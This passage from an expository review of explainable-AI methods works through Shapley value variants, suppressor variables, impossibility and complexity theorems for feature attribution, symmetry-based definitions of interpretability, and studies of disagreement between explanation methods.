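- Patients with X1 = 0 are in the first and last rows of the table. Their outputs are +1 and −1, so v(1) = 0.
- Patients with X2 = 1 are in the first and third rows. Their outputs are also +1 and −1, so v(2) = 0.

The conditional scores are

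φ₁ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = ½

φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = ½

Each pair of scores is exact and adds up to 1. The pairs differ only because v(2) is 1 under one definition and 0 under the other.

The marginal scores measure how far each value in the patient's record moves the model's output from the average output. When a model adds up weighted features, a feature's marginal score is its weight times its distance from its own average. This patient's reading is exactly average, so its marginal score is zero. The conditional scores measure how much knowing each value would help someone guess the output. Neither value helps by itself, but together they determine the output, so they get equal conditional scores.

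We could also ask which features are associated with the disease. Half of the patients with X2 = 1 have the disease, and so do half of those with X2 = −1, so the instrument error, X2, is not associated with it. The reading has a correlation of about 0.71 with the disease across all patients.

The model uses the recorded instrument error to correct the reading, and the diagnosis is certain. A doctor who saw only the marginal scores might well be alarmed, because the diagnosis would seem to depend entirely on the error.

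The scores also vary between patients with the same diagnosis. For a patient with X1 = 2 and X2 = −1, the output is again 1, but the marginal scores are 2 and −1, and the conditional scores are 1 and 0. A reading of 2 proves that the patient has the disease, so knowing the error as well adds no information.

### Changing the record and changing the instrument

Suppose someone changes X2 from 1 to −1 in the first patient's record and leaves the reading at 0. The output changes from 1 to −1, so by Woodward's conditions the recorded error is part of what explains the output.

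Now suppose a technician adjusts the instrument itself so that its real error is −1. The patient still has the disease, so the reading becomes 1 − (−1) = 2 and the output is 2 − 1 = 1, as before. Haufe and colleagues point out that no change to the real error would affect this model's output. So "The diagnosis would have been different if the error had been −1" is true if "the error" means the recorded number and false if it means the instrument's real error. Janzing and colleagues avoid this confusion by using separate symbols for an object's true features and the numbers given to the program.

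Marginal averaging has a related difficulty. To calculate v(2), we ran the model on a record that no patient can have, with X1 = 2 and X2 = 1, for which the output is 3. Watson cites a more vivid case from Hooker and Mentch, in which shuffling pregnancy status between records makes a model predict outcomes for pregnant men.

Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, object that models are unreliable on inputs unlike any in their training data, and that models which fit the same data equally well can disagree on such inputs. In our example, suppose a second model adds the two features but limits the result to between −1 and 1. It agrees with the first model on all four kinds of patient, but its output for the impossible record is 1 instead of 3, so v(2) falls to ½ and the marginal scores become ¼ and ¾. The conditional scores stay at ½ and ½.

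So two models whose predictions match for every possible patient can get different marginal scores. It is hard to see why this difference should matter to the patient, but it is useful to an engineer who wants to know what the software would do with corrupted data. Freiesleben and König accept that such probing has a place in debugging.

### Faithful to what?

Watson argues that everyone wants explanations to be faithful, but many researchers don't make clear whether that means faithful to the model or to the process in the world that produced the data. He calls this problem "ambiguous fidelity". When Jack asks about his diagnosis, he may want to know what about the program led to this output, or which facts about his body account for the disease.

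Watson uses this distinction to settle a dispute about SHAP. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced the method in 2017, defined it with conditional averages but computed marginal ones, which they presented as an approximation. Other researchers then proposed versions closer to the conditional definition. Janzing and colleagues objected to these versions, arguing that marginal averages had been the right choice from the start. In our example, using marginal instead of conditional averages changes the scores from ½ and ½ to 0 and 1, so the dispute is about more than precision.

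According to Watson, the dispute is resolved once people say what they are asking. He recommends marginal measures for questions about the model, such as whether it relies on a patient's race, and conditional measures for questions about the world, such as which biological marker a successful model has found. He borrows an example from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, in which someone asks whether there is beer in the fridge. They may want a drink or room for the groceries, and we need to know which before we can judge the answer.

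The calculation supports Watson's main point, since the two pairs of scores don't contradict each other. But it doesn't support his pairing of conditional measures with questions about the world. The model in the example is always right, so prediction errors can't explain why the conditional scores give half the credit to a laboratory instrument error that has nothing to do with the disease. These scores would mislead a researcher looking for biological markers.

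Watson's own formal definitions show why this happens. He describes each kind of measure as a test of a different hypothesis:

- A marginal measure tests whether the feature is independent of the target and the other features taken together.
- A conditional measure tests whether the feature is independent of the target once we know the other features.

Both hypotheses are false of X2. It is related to the reading, and once we know that the reading is 0, we can tell for certain from X2 whether the patient has the disease. X2 is independent of the disease when we know nothing else, but neither kind of measure tests for that. There are therefore at least three questions, not counting what would happen if someone adjusted the instrument.

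Watson does say that discovery requires a causal model of the system being studied, in addition to conditional scores. Anyone with such a model would know that X2 affects the reading and not the disease, but then the causal model prevents the mistake, not the conditional score.

### Scores for features unrelated to the target

Haufe and colleagues turn the question about association into a requirement, which they call the statistical association property. A method has this property if it marks a feature as important only when the feature is statistically associated with the target. SHAP lacks it with either kind of averaging, because both give our patient's X2 a score above zero.

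Many other methods lack it too. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for the scores that popular methods produce in a similar problem, where two features share random noise but only one contains the signal. The following all gave weight to the suppressor:

- LIME, gradients and integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a reference input.
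- Counterfactual explanations, because the nearest input with a different output differs in both features.
- Partial dependence plots, which show the average output as one feature varies.
- Permutation importance, which measures how much accuracy falls after someone shuffles a feature.
- Pixel flipping, a common test of faithfulness that removes features and measures the damage.

Looking only at the highest scores doesn't help, since a suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature. A readable model doesn't solve the problem either. The model f = X1 + X2 is very simple, but someone who saw its two equal weights could easily conclude that the reading and the error are equally good signs of disease.

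Wilming and colleagues also found methods that gave the suppressor a score of exactly zero. One of them, Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In our example, this gives 1 for the reading and 0 for the error. Unlike SHAP, Pattern gives the same scores for every patient. Wilming and colleagues note that real suppressors are unlikely to be perfectly unrelated to the target. If a suppressor carries a little information about the target on its own, its score should no longer be zero, but nobody has established what it should be.

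Examples like these prove that a method can credit irrelevant features, but they can't show how often this happens with real data. Haufe and colleagues say that suppressors are common. In one of their examples, a disease might depend on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a good model would use age to adjust the reading.

The property is also less demanding than it sounds, because a method that scored every feature zero would have it. Haufe and colleagues consider the property necessary for a good explanation but accept that it isn't sufficient. More seriously, it can rule out features that matter. Suppose a disease occurs exactly when two independent features, each +1 or −1, have the same sign. Neither feature is associated with the disease by itself, but together they determine it. Any method with the property would have to give both features a score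 of zero, so for problems like this one the property isn't necessary for a good explanation.

### Crediting whatever the model uses

Haufe and colleagues think that methods need the property for most purposes, including checking whether a model works properly. An earlier argument by Janzing and colleagues can serve as a reply. They treat a model's inputs as causes of its output, whatever the causal relations between the real features, so a score about the model should reflect what the model does with its inputs. On this view, X2 deserves its credit because the model adds it to the reading.

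Their argument also counts against conditional scores. They describe a program that outputs its first feature and ignores its second. Both features are 0 or 1, and they always match in the data. When both are 1, the output is ½ above average. Conditional scores give ¼ to each feature, including the ignored one, because knowing either value reveals the output. Marginal scores give the full ½ to the first feature.

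This seems decisive if the question is which inputs the program uses. Their experiments add less, because they defined a feature's true contribution as its weight times its distance from average, which for a linear model is the marginal score. Marginal scores were closer to this standard than conditional ones, both for linear functions on simulated data and for linear models fitted to data from smartphone motion sensors. Someone who preferred the conditional definition would reject the standard.

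Whether a score should credit suppressors depends on what someone wants to check. Suppose the laboratory stops measuring the instrument error and the software fills in 0 instead. Our patient's output falls from 1 to 0, and the model's output no longer shows whether the disease is present. An engineer trying to anticipate this failure would need to know that the model depends on X2, and a method with the statistical association property would not reveal this. But for a doctor checking the model against medical knowledge, a high score for X2 would make a good model look unreasonable.

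### Methods designed to ignore suppressors

Martin and Haufe change the Shapley formula so that suppressors get no credit. When they assess one feature, they ask what we would expect if someone had set the other features to their values, rather than if we had only observed those values. They also predict the disease itself, whereas SHAP predicts the model's output.

For our patient, a reading of 0 by itself leaves the chance of disease at one half, so it contributes 0. If someone had set the error to 1, a reading of 0 would mean that the patient has the disease, so it contributes 1. The reading's score is the average of the two, ½. The error by itself also contributes 0. If someone had set the reading to 0, the reading would no longer depend on the disease or the error, so knowing the error would still reveal nothing about the disease. The error's score is therefore 0.

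These scores add up to ½ although the output is 1, so the method lacks the usual guarantee that the scores sum to the output. It also requires a causal graph showing which features affect which, and in most applications nobody knows this for certain. Martin and Haufe tested the idea on 3,000 randomly generated linear systems with eight features each, using an algorithm to infer the causal graphs. Where a second feature affected the first one's importance mainly through this kind of misleading association, ordinary conditioning usually changed the result a lot and their version left it unchanged. However, the method is designed to describe the process behind the data rather than any particular model, so it can't reveal that a model has learned something wrong.

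*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces PatternLocal, which stays closer to the model and doesn't need a causal graph. It starts with a simple weighted sum fitted around one case, as in LIME. It then measures how strongly each feature varies with the output of that sum across similar cases in the training data. If we apply it to all four kinds of patient with equal weight, it gives 1 for the reading and 0 for the error.

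Gjølbye and colleagues tested it on brain scans with artificial lesions added, so the correct regions were known. The methods scored either pixels or small patches of each scan. The table shows how far the importance would have to move to match the lesions, as a share of the greatest possible distance, so lower numbers are better.

| Method | All scores | Only scores above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 |
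| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 |
| Laplace edge detector | 0.131 | 0.185 |

When all scores count, PatternLocal barely beats LIME and does worse than an edge detector, which doesn't use the model. It comes first only when the comparison includes just the highest scores. Gjølbye and colleagues defend this restriction by arguing that people often consider only the most important regions. That is reasonable, but even then about 83% of the importance PatternLocal assigned fell outside the lesions, partly because the patches were coarse. The figure for integrated gradients was 54%, although it varied greatly between scans. The researchers also used the known positions of lesions to tune PatternLocal and LIME, which a hospital usually couldn't do with real patients.

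PatternLocal did better on some artificial images with simpler shapes, and in a small test problem it reduced a suppressor's score almost to zero. In that problem, the label depends on whether two hidden signals have the same sign, so neither informative feature is individually associated with the label. PatternLocal still assigns importance to both. This is surely the right result, but it means the method lacks the statistical association property as Haufe and colleagues define it.

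### Defining the problem before the algorithm

Haufe and colleagues blame these difficulties on the order in which researchers work. They say that researchers typically design an algorithm first and then look for uses. Their example is LIME, whose inventors never defined which features it ought to highlight. Without such a definition, whatever LIME highlights counts as important, and nobody can show that it is wrong. They propose this order instead:

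1. Find out what information the people involved need.
2. Turn those needs into formally defined problems.
3. Design methods that solve these problems.
4. Analyze mathematically whether the methods meet the requirements.
5. Test them on data where the correct answer is known.
6. Improve other qualities, such as robustness.

Freiesleben and König similarly complain that many papers propose an explanation technique without saying what it is for, and they ask whether researchers want to explain the model or the real phenomenon it represents. Even a single kind of explanation may need different rules for different purposes. A counterfactual that tells a loan applicant how to get approved shouldn't mention age, because nobody can become younger. But if the applicant wants to challenge the decision as age discrimination, the counterfactual may need to mention age.

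Freiesleben and König disagree with Haufe and colleagues about what has gone wrong, though. They consider it a misconception that explanation methods can be wrong, because each method correctly describes a particular aspect of the model. Our two pairs of Shapley values are both correct by their own definitions. But if a doctor has asked which measurements are signs of the disease, a score of 1 for the instrument error is a wrong answer. Calling the method correct doesn't help the doctor unless someone has also explained what it measures.

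Defining the problem first would prevent many such mistakes, but it still requires judgment. Haufe and colleagues admit that nobody can formally prove that a formal definition captures what people wanted, and they suggest that experts from different fields agree on one together. In our example, the doctor and the engineer would probably need separate problem definitions, and the instrument error would matter only to the engineer's.

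## Theorems about what explanation methods can achieve

Working through a small model by hand can show that two definitions disagree, but not whether someone could design a method that avoids the problem. A theorem can settle that, because it starts from a definition, such as a list of properties that an explanation should have, and establishes what follows for every method that fits, including methods nobody has invented yet. However, it can't show that the definition itself is the right one.

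### One score for opposite behavior

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study feature attribution methods with two properties:

- A method is complete if the scores for a case add up to the model's output for that case minus its average output over a baseline. The baseline can be one reference case or a whole dataset.
- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

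SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, which is why many people consider them more reliable than plain gradients. But when a model has only one feature, completeness requires the score to be the output minus the baseline output. Suppose the baseline is 0, the input is 1, and we compare the models f(z) = z and g(z) = 3z − 2z².

| Input z | f(z) | g(z) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
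| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.08 |
| 1 (the case to explain) | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.88 |

The feature gets a score of 1 − 0 = 1 in both models. Yet raising the input from 1 increases the output of f and reduces the output of g. Someone who wants a higher output and knows only the score can't tell whether to raise the input.

Models that behave identically near the input can also get different scores. For example, a model could equal z for inputs above ½ but rise to 5 as the input falls to 0. This model is identical to f near 1, but its score is 1 − 5 = −4.

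The general theorem is about a user who sees only the scores and has to decide between two possible behaviors near the input, for example whether the output rises or falls as one feature increases. Let a be the user's chance of answering "rises" when that is correct, and b the chance of answering "falls" when that is correct, each measured on the model where that chance is lowest. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a + b can't exceed 1. A user can reach that limit without looking at the scores, by tossing a coin (½ + ½) or always answering "rises" (1 + 0).

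The proof generalizes the example. The scores depend on the model's output at the baseline, which is usually far from the input. We can therefore choose any behavior near the input and then change the model elsewhere to give the feature any score. A rising model and a falling model can then have the same score, so the user can't tell them apart by the score. The argument requires models flexible enough to allow these changes, such as neural networks. It doesn't apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer.

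The theorem is about the least favorable model, but Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to think such models may not be rare in practice. They analyzed a very simple family of models, azⁿ − z, where a is drawn from a normal distribution, and showed that under mild conditions on the baseline the score has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of them. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and used the scores to infer whether to raise or lower a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method was about as good as guessing.

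Like the Shapley values in the instrument example, the score of 1 is correct by its own definition, but it is a mistake to read it as a prediction of what happens if the feature changes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an example, a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival results.

They propose identifying what the user wants to do, which they call the end-task, and then running the model on the inputs that matter for it. For f and g, one run at 1.1 is enough. It is harder to tell whether a watermark covering ten pixels affects a model's output. If the output can't change faster than the inputs, about 20,000 runs will detect over 90% of models whose output shifts by more than 1% when the pixels change by 5%, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach suits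 narrow questions. It also requires access to the model, which Jack doesn't have.

### Advice that has to jump

This theorem doesn't apply to counterfactual explanations, because the changes they recommend don't have to add up to any particular total. But the result in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2023) covers any method that assigns a number to each feature. A counterfactual does this if we count the recommended change in each feature as that feature's score.

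Fokkema and colleagues consider people who want a better outcome and can change their features only by a limited amount. They define two properties:

- A method is recourse sensitive if, whenever some change within a person's reach would be good enough, the scores point in the direction of such a change.
- A method is robust if the scores vary continuously with the input, so that a tiny difference between two people never makes their scores jump.

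For some continuous models, no explanation method can be both recourse sensitive and robust. Each property is possible alone, since counterfactual explanations are always recourse sensitive and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, is always robust.

The model f(x) = x² illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose people want to raise the output by at least 1 and can move x by at most 2. Anyone with x above ¾ has to move right, because moving left by 2 doesn't raise the output enough. Similarly, anyone below −¾ has to move left. Between these values, both directions work. A recourse-sensitive score is therefore positive above ¾ and negative below −¾. If it is also continuous, it must be zero at some point in between, where it gives no direction even though both directions work.

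Fokkema and colleagues illustrate this with a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For one rejected picture, LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods each gave every pixel the same score. A user who followed these scores would lighten or darken the whole picture evenly, or leave it unchanged, so the contrast would stay the same.

There are several ways to avoid this conflict. If the inputs with acceptable outcomes form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside the set, the nearest acceptable input is always unique and counterfactual explanations have both properties. This condition holds for linear classifiers but for few of the models people use. Reporting a set of directions instead of one is more promising. Someone at x = 0 would be told that moving either way works, and the set can change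 more gradually than a single recommendation. Rewriting the features in more abstract terms may also help, if the model is linear in those terms.

Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness before recourse, which seems right. The usual reason for demanding robustness is that similar people should have similar options. People near zero in the example do have similar options, since they can all move in either direction. The explanation jumps only because it has to give one direction, so the theorem counts against single-direction explanations more than against explaining such models.

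Fokkema and colleagues' theorem applies where the right advice switches direction, whereas the one by Bilodeau and colleagues can apply at any input, but only to complete and linear methods.

### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Robustness in this sense concerns small changes to the input while the model stays fixed. We might also want an explanation to survive retraining the model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider rankings of features by their overall importance and define three properties:

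- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the first has the higher importance score in that model.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, without ties. This has nothing to do with completeness as Bilodeau and colleagues define it.

They prove that no ranking can have all three properties if training can produce two models that rank some pair of features in opposite orders. This often happens with correlated features, because a model can rely on either one and predict about equally well.

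The proof is short. Suppose one credit model gives income a higher score than the debt-to-income ratio, and another model from the same training procedure does the reverse. A complete ranking has to put one feature above the other, say income. A stable ranking then puts income higher for the second model too. But a faithful ranking has to put the debt-to-income ratio higher for the second model, which is a contradiction.

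This result follows almost directly from its premise, so the interesting question is how often the premise holds. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 models on each with XGBoost, a popular program that combines many decision trees, and changing only the random seed. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about how to rank the two. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable.

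A dataset counts as unstable if just three of the 20 models differ from the rest on one pair of features. This low bar helps explain why the unstable share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for larger ones, which have many more pairs. Caraker and colleagues call the overall figure of 68% conservative because 20 models can miss some instability. But chance can also push a pair over the threshold, so the figure could be too low or too high. They also tried three settings for the training program on eight of the datasets, and between 50% and 75% of those were unstable.

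Correlation alone doesn't make the importance ranking of two features unstable. In data from the lender Lending Club, three pairs of features were correlated, but their rankings were stable because one feature in each pair was clearly more important. By contrast, two measurements of tumor size in a breast cancer dataset had a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped 48% of the time.

Whether instability matters depends on the question. Jack can learn from a faithful ranking what the model that diagnosed him relied on, even if a retrained model would have relied on something else. A researcher looking for signs of the disease has more reason to want a stable ranking. Caraker and colleagues make a similar distinction between explaining one model and explaining what a class of models tends to learn. Since faithfulness serves the first purpose and stability the second, their theorem shows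 that one full ranking can't always serve both.

In a simulated lending system, 43% of rejected applicants would have received a different main reason from at least one of 25 retrained models. An applicant might find a reason arbitrary even if it is faithful to the model that produced it. But that complaint is partly about the choice of model, which no explanation method can fix.

Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness. They train about 25 models, average the SHAP importance scores and report a tie where the models don't support a clear order. The deployed model stays the same. In simulations with correlated features, averaging reduced the rate at which pairs of features switched order from 16–19% to 3–4%. The two tumor measurements needed 50 models. The average describes what such models usually rely on, so for debugging a deployed model they recommend also reporting its own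 SHAP values, with a warning.

They also checked their proofs of 305 theorems and lemmas with Lean, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical argument. Translating the work into Lean exposed two inconsistencies in their original assumptions. The main theorem assumes only that some models disagree, while other results assume more about how training works. One verified formula predicts that when two features have a correlation of 0.95, boosted trees will use the dominant one about ten times as often as the other. With trees three levels deep, the measured ratio was 1.3. The proof is correct, but the formula's assumptions don't describe those trees well.

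### The cost of computing an exact explanation

So far the obstacle has been a conflict between demands. If everyone agrees on one definition, the only remaining problem is the technical one of computing the result. Researchers can use complexity theory, which studies how many steps a computation needs, to determine how hard that is.

A problem is called tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. No one knows of such an algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe none exists. #P-hard problems, which involve counting solutions instead of finding one, are probably harder still.

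#### Shapley values

The formula for a Shapley value uses the model's expected output for every possible set of known features. There are four such sets with two features and more than a billion with 30. Some models allow shortcuts. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) prove that when the features are independent, computing SHAP scores is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output, so shortcuts exist for the models whose average output is easy to compute.

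Half of the proof is easy: the scores add up to the output minus the average output, so subtracting their sum from the output gives the average. The other half computes the model's average under several altered sets of feature probabilities, which gives enough linear equations to recover the sums in the Shapley formula.

Exact SHAP scores are therefore tractable for linear regression and decision trees, but #P-hard for logistic regression and for neural networks with sigmoid units. Logistic regression passes a weighted sum through a simple curve, and people usually consider it readable. So someone could understand such a model completely and still be unable to compute its exact SHAP scores.

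When features depend on each other, we have to choose between marginal and conditional averages. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, show that this choice affects how hard the scores are to compute. For decision trees and linear regression, marginal scores take polynomial time even when the features depend on each other in quite complicated ways, while conditional scores are NP-hard over an ordinary dataset. The results are similar for tree ensembles that add up the trees' outputs, but if the trees vote on a category, marginal scores are hard as well. For neural networks, even the simplest variant, in which a single reference record supplies all the missing values, is hard.

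This influences the conceptual choice of which scores to use. A developer who needs scores for a decision tree on a short deadline will probably use marginal ones, whether or not they are suited to the user's question.

In practice, most programs approximate Shapley values. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) shows that if we treat finding the scores as an optimization problem, a polynomial-time method can guarantee a solution close to the best by the measure being optimized. But guaranteeing that every individual score is within a fixed factor of its true value is NP-hard in many settings. Suppose every set of features has the value 0 except possibly one. If there is no exception, all the scores are zero, and otherwise some aren't. An estimate within a fixed factor of zero must be exactly zero, so the program has to determine whether the exceptional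 set exists. With a black box, this can mean trying nearly every set.

#### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that guarantees the output whatever the other features are. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a journal whose software rejects a paper because it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, regardless of everything else. In the earlier example with an instrument error, a reading of 2 is a sufficient reason for the diagnosis. For a patient with a reading of 0 and an error of 1, the only sufficient reason is the whole record.

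Short reasons are more useful, so the natural task is to find the shortest. Barceló and colleagues compare its difficulty with that of two other questions, for models with yes-or-no features:

| Question about the model | Decision diagrams, including trees | Weighted sum with a threshold | Multilayer neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that flips the output? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
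| What is the shortest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of completing a partial record give a positive output? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class NP. A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem would probably stay hard even for a computer that could solve NP-complete problems instantly.

Barceló and colleagues suggest treating one class of models as more interpretable than another if such questions are easier for a computer to answer for it. On this measure neural networks are never more interpretable than trees or weighted sums and are usually less so, as most people would expect. But trees do better on one question and weighted sums on another, so it makes little sense to call either more interpretable without saying what we want to know. Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have found the right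 notion of interpretability, and a problem that is easy for a computer may be hard for a person.

A strict sufficient reason can be so long that it is useless, so researchers have relaxed the definition to require only that the output stays the same with some chosen probability, such as 95%. This can make a reason harder to compute. Suppose a model diagnoses a disease unless the patient has symptom A without symptom B, and the symptoms are independent and each affects half of patients. Three quarters of all patients get the diagnosis. For a patient with both symptoms, fixing only A lowers the probability of the diagnosis to one half, and fixing B as well raises it to 1. Because adding a feature can make a reason weaker, we can't reliably shorten a long reason by dropping features one at a time.

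Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, prove that this difficulty disappears for global explanations, which describe the model's behavior averaged over many cases. Fixing another feature never lowers the average probability of getting the same output as the case in question. In the example, this probability is 5/8 when we fix nothing and 3/4 when we fix symptom A. Dropping features one at a time therefore finds a set with no removable feature. This takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks, as long as we average over a fixed dataset.

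For a single prediction, the same task is NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles. An earlier result cited by Bassan and colleagues shows that it can be NP-hard even for one decision tree. Finding the shortest reason for one prediction is harder, since no polynomial-time method can guarantee a length within any fixed factor of the best unless P = NP. When features are independent, such a guarantee is possible for the global version.

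So finding out what a model generally relies on can be easier than finding the short reason Jack asked for to explain his diagnosis. But these results concern the worst case. With ten features, a computer can try all 1,024 subsets, and a large model may have enough structure to make an exact answer feasible. Hardness results mainly give us reason not to expect one algorithm that is fast, exact and suitable for every model.

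### Defining interpretability through symmetries

The definitions in all these theorems come from existing methods or common demands. Two proposals from 2026 try to improve on these definitions using mathematical symmetries, which are changes that leave some property the same. For example, turning a square by 90 degrees doesn't change its shape.

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, argue that existing definitions can't be tested and don't tell anyone how to build an interpretable model. They propose four conditions:

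- **Inference equivariance.** Translating the input into the user's terms and predicting with the user's mental model gives the same answer as running the real model and translating its output.
- **Information invariance.** A much shorter summary of the input keeps everything that is relevant to the output.
- **Concept-closure invariance.** Translation preserves meaning, so that a concept applies to the same objects before and after.
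- **Structural invariance.** The model belongs to a class that the user can reason about, such as linear models for someone who thinks in linear terms.

The first condition is the main one. It expresses as an equation Páez's idea that people show understanding by predicting correctly. Checking it directly is usually impossible, because even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has about 10³⁰ possible versions. The second condition is meant to reduce this work by giving the user a short summary, so that they can ignore the pixels. Barbiero and colleagues reject ordinary feature attribution because it scores the original features and doesn't guarantee that such a summary exists.

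If we accept these conditions, there is a definite answer to whether a model is interpretable to a given user, and the designer can learn from a failure what to change. But the framework takes the user's mental models as given, and it is only a hypothesis that its four conditions are enough. For Jack's doctor, somebody would first have to find out which concepts the doctor uses and what kinds of rules the doctor can follow, which is most of what made the conceptual problem difficult.

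*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with some of the same authors, states its assumptions about the user more explicitly. It describes a "bounded formal user" with a fixed vocabulary, a way of judging how well each word applies to an object, and limited time. A model is interpretable to this user if it uses words as the user does, its output depends only on the concepts those words express, and it combines the concepts in ways the user can follow.

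These premises imply conditions that a computer can measure. For instance, if enlarging an apple in a picture raises the user's score for "size", it should also raise the model's score. Developers can penalize violations during training or design a model that can't violate the conditions. The researchers report that language models built this way perform as well as equivalent opaque ones, and conclude that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability comes from how people design models.

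The paper allows for other premises, which would produce different but consistent theories, much as changing Euclid's postulates produces different geometries. This fairly describes what a formal definition can offer. It also means that we can't use the mathematics to determine which theory fits a real doctor, whose vocabulary may be vague and may change during a conversation.

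## Computational tests of explanation methods

Many of these theorems concern worst cases, and a method that fails in the worst case may still work well on the models people use. Researchers therefore also run explanation methods and measure how well they do, but they have no known correct explanations to compare the results against. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) gives the example of a network that recognizes birds. An outline of the bird may not be the right explanation, because the network may also rely on the background. Every test therefore needs a substitute for the right explanation, and choosing one requires an assumption about what an explanation is.

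| Test | What researchers do | What they assume |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Explain the same output with several methods | Good methods agree |
| Randomization | Replace the model's learned parameters with random numbers | A good explanation changes when the model does |
| Deletion | Remove the features a method ranks highest | Removing important features changes the output most |
| Planted answer | Create data in which they know which features determine the target | A good explanation highlights those features |

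### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, started by asking users what counts as disagreement. They interviewed 25 data scientists from three American companies in technology and finance. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They considered two explanations to disagree if:

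- The top features were different. For 21 of them, the top features were the most critical information, and they typically looked at the first five to ten.
- The top features were in a different order (18 people).
- A top feature pushed the output in opposite directions (19 people). One had seen bankruptcy count toward a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.
- Two features of interest, such as salary and credit score, changed places (16 people).

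All but one thought it made no sense to compare the scores themselves, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different quantities.

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared features with the same rank, sign agreement only those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement only those that match on both. If one method's top three features are income, age and debt, and another's are income, debt and age, feature agreement is 1 but rank agreement is ⅓. The last two measures compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features. One is a rank correlation, and the other is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

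The study compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP (a sampling version of SHAP), plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, and gradient × input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. It tested them on records of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each, 1,000 German loan applications with 20 features each, news articles, and photographs. The models ranged from logistic regression to neural networks.

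The methods often disagreed. For a neural network trained on the defendants, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants, meaning that the two methods tended to rank features in opposite orders. On news text, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. Results for photographs depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and KernelSHAP scored large patches and had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001. Some of this disagreement reflects how strict the measures are, and Krishna and colleagues found slightly less of it with more lenient ones.

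Disagreement was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models may be harder to approximate, so that different methods produce different false explanations. But much of the disagreement probably arises because the methods define importance differently. Plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs did not agree well. We would expect this even if every calculation were perfect, because when a model adds up weighted features, plain gradients and SmoothGrad both give the weight, while gradient × input and integrated gradients (starting from zero) both give the weight times the feature's value. Sampling noise is unlikely to be the main cause, because the researchers used many more samples than usual or continued until the scores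 settled.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being mistaken, because they may answer different questions. Users therefore risk choosing an explanation that doesn't answer their own question. Agreement between two methods doesn't prove that they are right, since they could share a flaw.

Krishna and colleagues' second study suggests that this is likely. They showed 25 people, about half from universities and half from companies, five pairs of explanations chosen because they conflicted. Twelve of these people had also taken part in the interviews. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time and gradient × input 7% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Of the 14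 participants who had met such conflicts at work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and two measured something like faithfulness.

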